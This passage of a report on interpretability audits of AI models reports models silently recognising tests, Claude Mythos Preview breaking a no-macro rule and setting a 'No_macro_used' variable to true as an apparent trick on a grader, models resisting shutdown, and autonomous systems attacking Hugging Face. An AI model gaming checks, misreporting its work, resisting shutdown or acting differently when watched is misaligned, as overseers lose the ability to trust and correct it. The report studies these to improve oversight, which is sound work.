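1 − (1 − r)⁵⁰

This is about 5% with r = 0.1% and about 39% with r = 1%. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them, but this check isn't precise enough to rule out an error rate of 1%. The low rate on Claude Code transcripts suggests that errors are rare on ordinary text. They could be more common on exam questions, where a description can easily sound as if it is about a test.

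The researchers checked the NLA measurement in two further ways. On six evaluations, they steered the model towards or away from a representation of being in a test, and the measurement rose or fell as expected each time. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to be more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab. The measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all 11, although some of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

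Together, these checks are good evidence that the NLA picks up something related to being in a test, but it is less clear that the label "evaluation awareness" fits every case. One description was counted as aware when its only sign of awareness was a remark that the task was consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. A model could recognise that format without thinking it is being tested. On a test for misconduct, the auditor needs to know whether the model thinks its actions have no real consequences, and recognising a format doesn't show that.

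The method can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, partly because a random sample of 50 tokens from a response of several thousand could easily miss the relevant passage. But even when the researchers looked at tokens next to the model's remarks about a test, the NLA's text didn't mention a test. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't recognised a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the scores to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being evaluated.

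They accept that a linear probe or a follow-up question to the model might also work. But the model might work out the answer to a question only when asked, or it might lie. They planned to include the NLA check in future audits.

Later models have the same problem. In Claude Mythos Preview, NLA descriptions suggested unspoken awareness of being tested in about 6.5% of audit turns, according to *White-Box Interpretability*, an online summary of the corresponding part of the model's system card. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5, that model's internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use, and the model mentions tests much more often than earlier models did. Anthropic has seen only modest effects on behaviour so far, but considers the trend worth watching closely.

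### A false flag in Claude Mythos Preview

The audit of Mythos Preview also found a case in which the model appeared to reason about a grader. During training, the model had to complete a programming task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", which it set to true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the NLA's text described the variable as a trick to mislead a grader, although the model had written nothing about a grader or a trick.

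Anyone reading the code could have seen that the variable was false. The NLA added a motive, which is harder to check. Carelessness could also explain the false variable, since the model might have set it before writing the rest of the program and then lost track of the rule.

The best support for this reading is the earlier experiment in which replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the NLA's text changed the numbers that Opus 4.6 chose. But that experiment used a different model and a different task. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt and the size of the reward, and the researchers had difficulty reproducing it through Anthropic's public service. The explanation of the macro case is therefore plausible but much less certain than that of the Russian replies.

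The model also keeps changing during the audit. The SAE analyses for Mythos Preview used various early versions, and *White-Box Interpretability* notes that a feature's effects can change during post-training. A label that researchers tested carefully on one version could therefore be wrong for the version people use.

### A test on faults that nobody planted

Researchers chose these cases because they were interesting, so the cases don't show how often the tools help. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* reported a more systematic test. Its authors include developers of activation oracles and NLAs, two of the three tools it tested.

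The researchers first needed a large set of natural faults with known causes. They ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations, and sampled 30 responses to each. Claude Opus 4.6 looked for unexpected behaviour in the responses. When it found some, it edited the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measured how often the behaviour occurred after each edit. Each investigation cost about one or two dollars.

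In one case, Gemma-3-27B had to explain a function called randomNum, which took inputs named "max" and "min". It said that randomNum(10, 2) returned numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returned numbers from 2 to 11. It made this mistake in 26 of 30 responses. When the investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the misleading names had apparently caused most of the errors.

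The researchers then gave another model, Claude Opus 4.8, the original transcript and a claim that a particular edit would change the behaviour, and asked it to estimate the probability that the claim was true. They counted a claim as true if the edit had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was 15 points or less. The false claims were fairly convincing because they came from edits the investigator had thought worth trying.

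Opus made predictions about the two main models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-8B. In some runs it had only the transcript, and in others it could also make up to five calls to an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the tools improved its predictions about either model. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions. The researchers also had Claude Fable 5 spend a night adjusting the prompts and settings for each tool, but this didn't help either.

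The tools changed some of Opus's answers. They sometimes revealed something useful, such as an association the model had memorised, but at other times misled Opus or left out the relevant information. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt at issue and the behaviour, but hardly ever linked them as cause and effect. The NLA's text included the causal relationship for only 0.6% of true claims. A list of active concepts might include both "max" and the wrong range without showing that the name led to the mistake.

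This is strong evidence that reading activations adds little to a careful reading of the transcript for predicting whether a given edit would change the behaviour. But the test supplied the question, and auditors often have to work out what to ask. In the case of the Russian replies, the NLA's output suggested a question that the researchers might not have thought of. Opus 4.8 was also much more capable than the models it was studying, so it may have got most of what it needed from the text.

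The test also excluded steering and other interventions, because changing the model's input or activations could come close to running the experiment itself. This was necessary for a fair test, but it ruled out the methods that gave the best evidence in the Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 audits. Auditors who can rerun the model should edit the prompt first, as DeepMind's team did with the models that resisted shutdown.

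Training models on the results of these investigations also made them better at predicting how edits would change their own behaviour, including in kinds of cases that weren't in the training data. An auditor could eventually ask such a model what had influenced its answer, then check the reply by editing the prompt.

### When a model has already done harm

Investigators of a real incident already know that a model did something harmful and need to find out why. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's autonomous systems attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's staff struggled to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders spoke several times with Goodfire, an interpretability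 startup.

The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work on neurons. This shows that a leading developer wanted interpretability badly enough to consider buying a company for it, but it isn't evidence that reading neurons would have explained the attack. Anthropic has also had incidents to explain, and Lindsey said the need to investigate them was one reason for the interpretability team's new priorities.

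Editing the prompt and running the model again is harder after an incident. Investigators can't repeat an attack on a real company, so they have to simulate it, and the model may recognise the simulation as a test. If they still have the same version of the model, they can avoid this problem by running it on the original transcript, recovering the activations and looking for features that influenced the harmful action.

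Audits and incident investigations may need a version of the model from long before release. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of the final model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Interpretability tools therefore have to work on intermediate versions, as Anthropic's researchers confirmed their SAE did for Sonnet 4.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs also seemed to work on related versions of a model, though they didn't study this carefully.

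### What outside assessors can check

Anthropic carried out all of these audits on its own Claude models. Outside auditors have usually had much less access. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, described its access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a June 2026 report that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve. METR could send the model prompts, read its raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and use OpenAI's answers to a questionnaire. With this access, METR could not have tested whether the label of a feature inside the model was accurate.

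After the Hugging Face attack, both companies promised to give outsiders access closer to what employees have. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its own risk assessments. If assessors could use a company's interpretability tools as employees do, they could run a feature on new examples, look for cases where its label is wrong, and suppress the feature to see what changes.

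OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which the company published in November, names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the terms for three of them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, and Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor | What it will study | What it can use |
|---|---|---|
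| Apollo Research | Whether models work covertly against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, transcripts, monitoring records |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, selected tests, transcripts, some of its own tools |
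| Goodfire | Model internals, to monitor and debug training | Its own interpretability platform |

Only Goodfire's terms explicitly include analysing a model's internals. METR's terms describe sampling from checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model. Sampling produces text, although someone with a checkpoint file could also extract activations from it. Apollo is also due to receive tools and computing power for independent tests, so it may be able to do more. If OpenAI reported that a feature for deception had stayed inactive throughout training, METR and Transluce would have to trust both the feature's label and the measurement, because they could not verify the report with the access described.

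Goodfire could check such a claim, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, who will use its findings to improve safety, though it will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, but he is glad that OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. A second company's reading of the activations is better for a regulator than the developer's alone, but the regulator still cannot repeat it.

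Outsiders can test an interpretability finding without seeing activations if the finding has implications for the model's outputs. For example, anyone able to send prompts to the early version of Opus 4.6 could have replaced "vodka" with "champagne". If a developer says that a model silently recognises its safety tests, Transluce could make those tests more realistic and see whether the model behaves worse. But without access to activations, outsiders have no direct way to check a claim that a model noticed something and behaved no differently.

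The assessors are also limited in what they can learn from staff and what they can publish. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, points out that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

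Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Its six-week pilot includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but Transluce can't publish results about such models. This restriction is important if, as Apollo argues, some of the worst incidents arise before release. Transluce will give an unredacted report to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and tell the public which access requests OpenAI refused.

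Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Readers might then know that Apollo had reached a conclusion and that some evidence was missing, but be unable to judge that evidence themselves.

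Outsiders can do much more with an open model. Ai2, a research institute that publishes its models and training data, reported in September 2026 that Goodfire had used them to predict how training would change a model's behaviour. Goodfire also traced unwanted behaviour to individual training examples and tested targeted fixes. Anyone with enough computing power can repeat this work on Ai2's model. Anthropic's researchers had searched training data in much the same way to explain the Russian replies, but only people inside the company could do that search.
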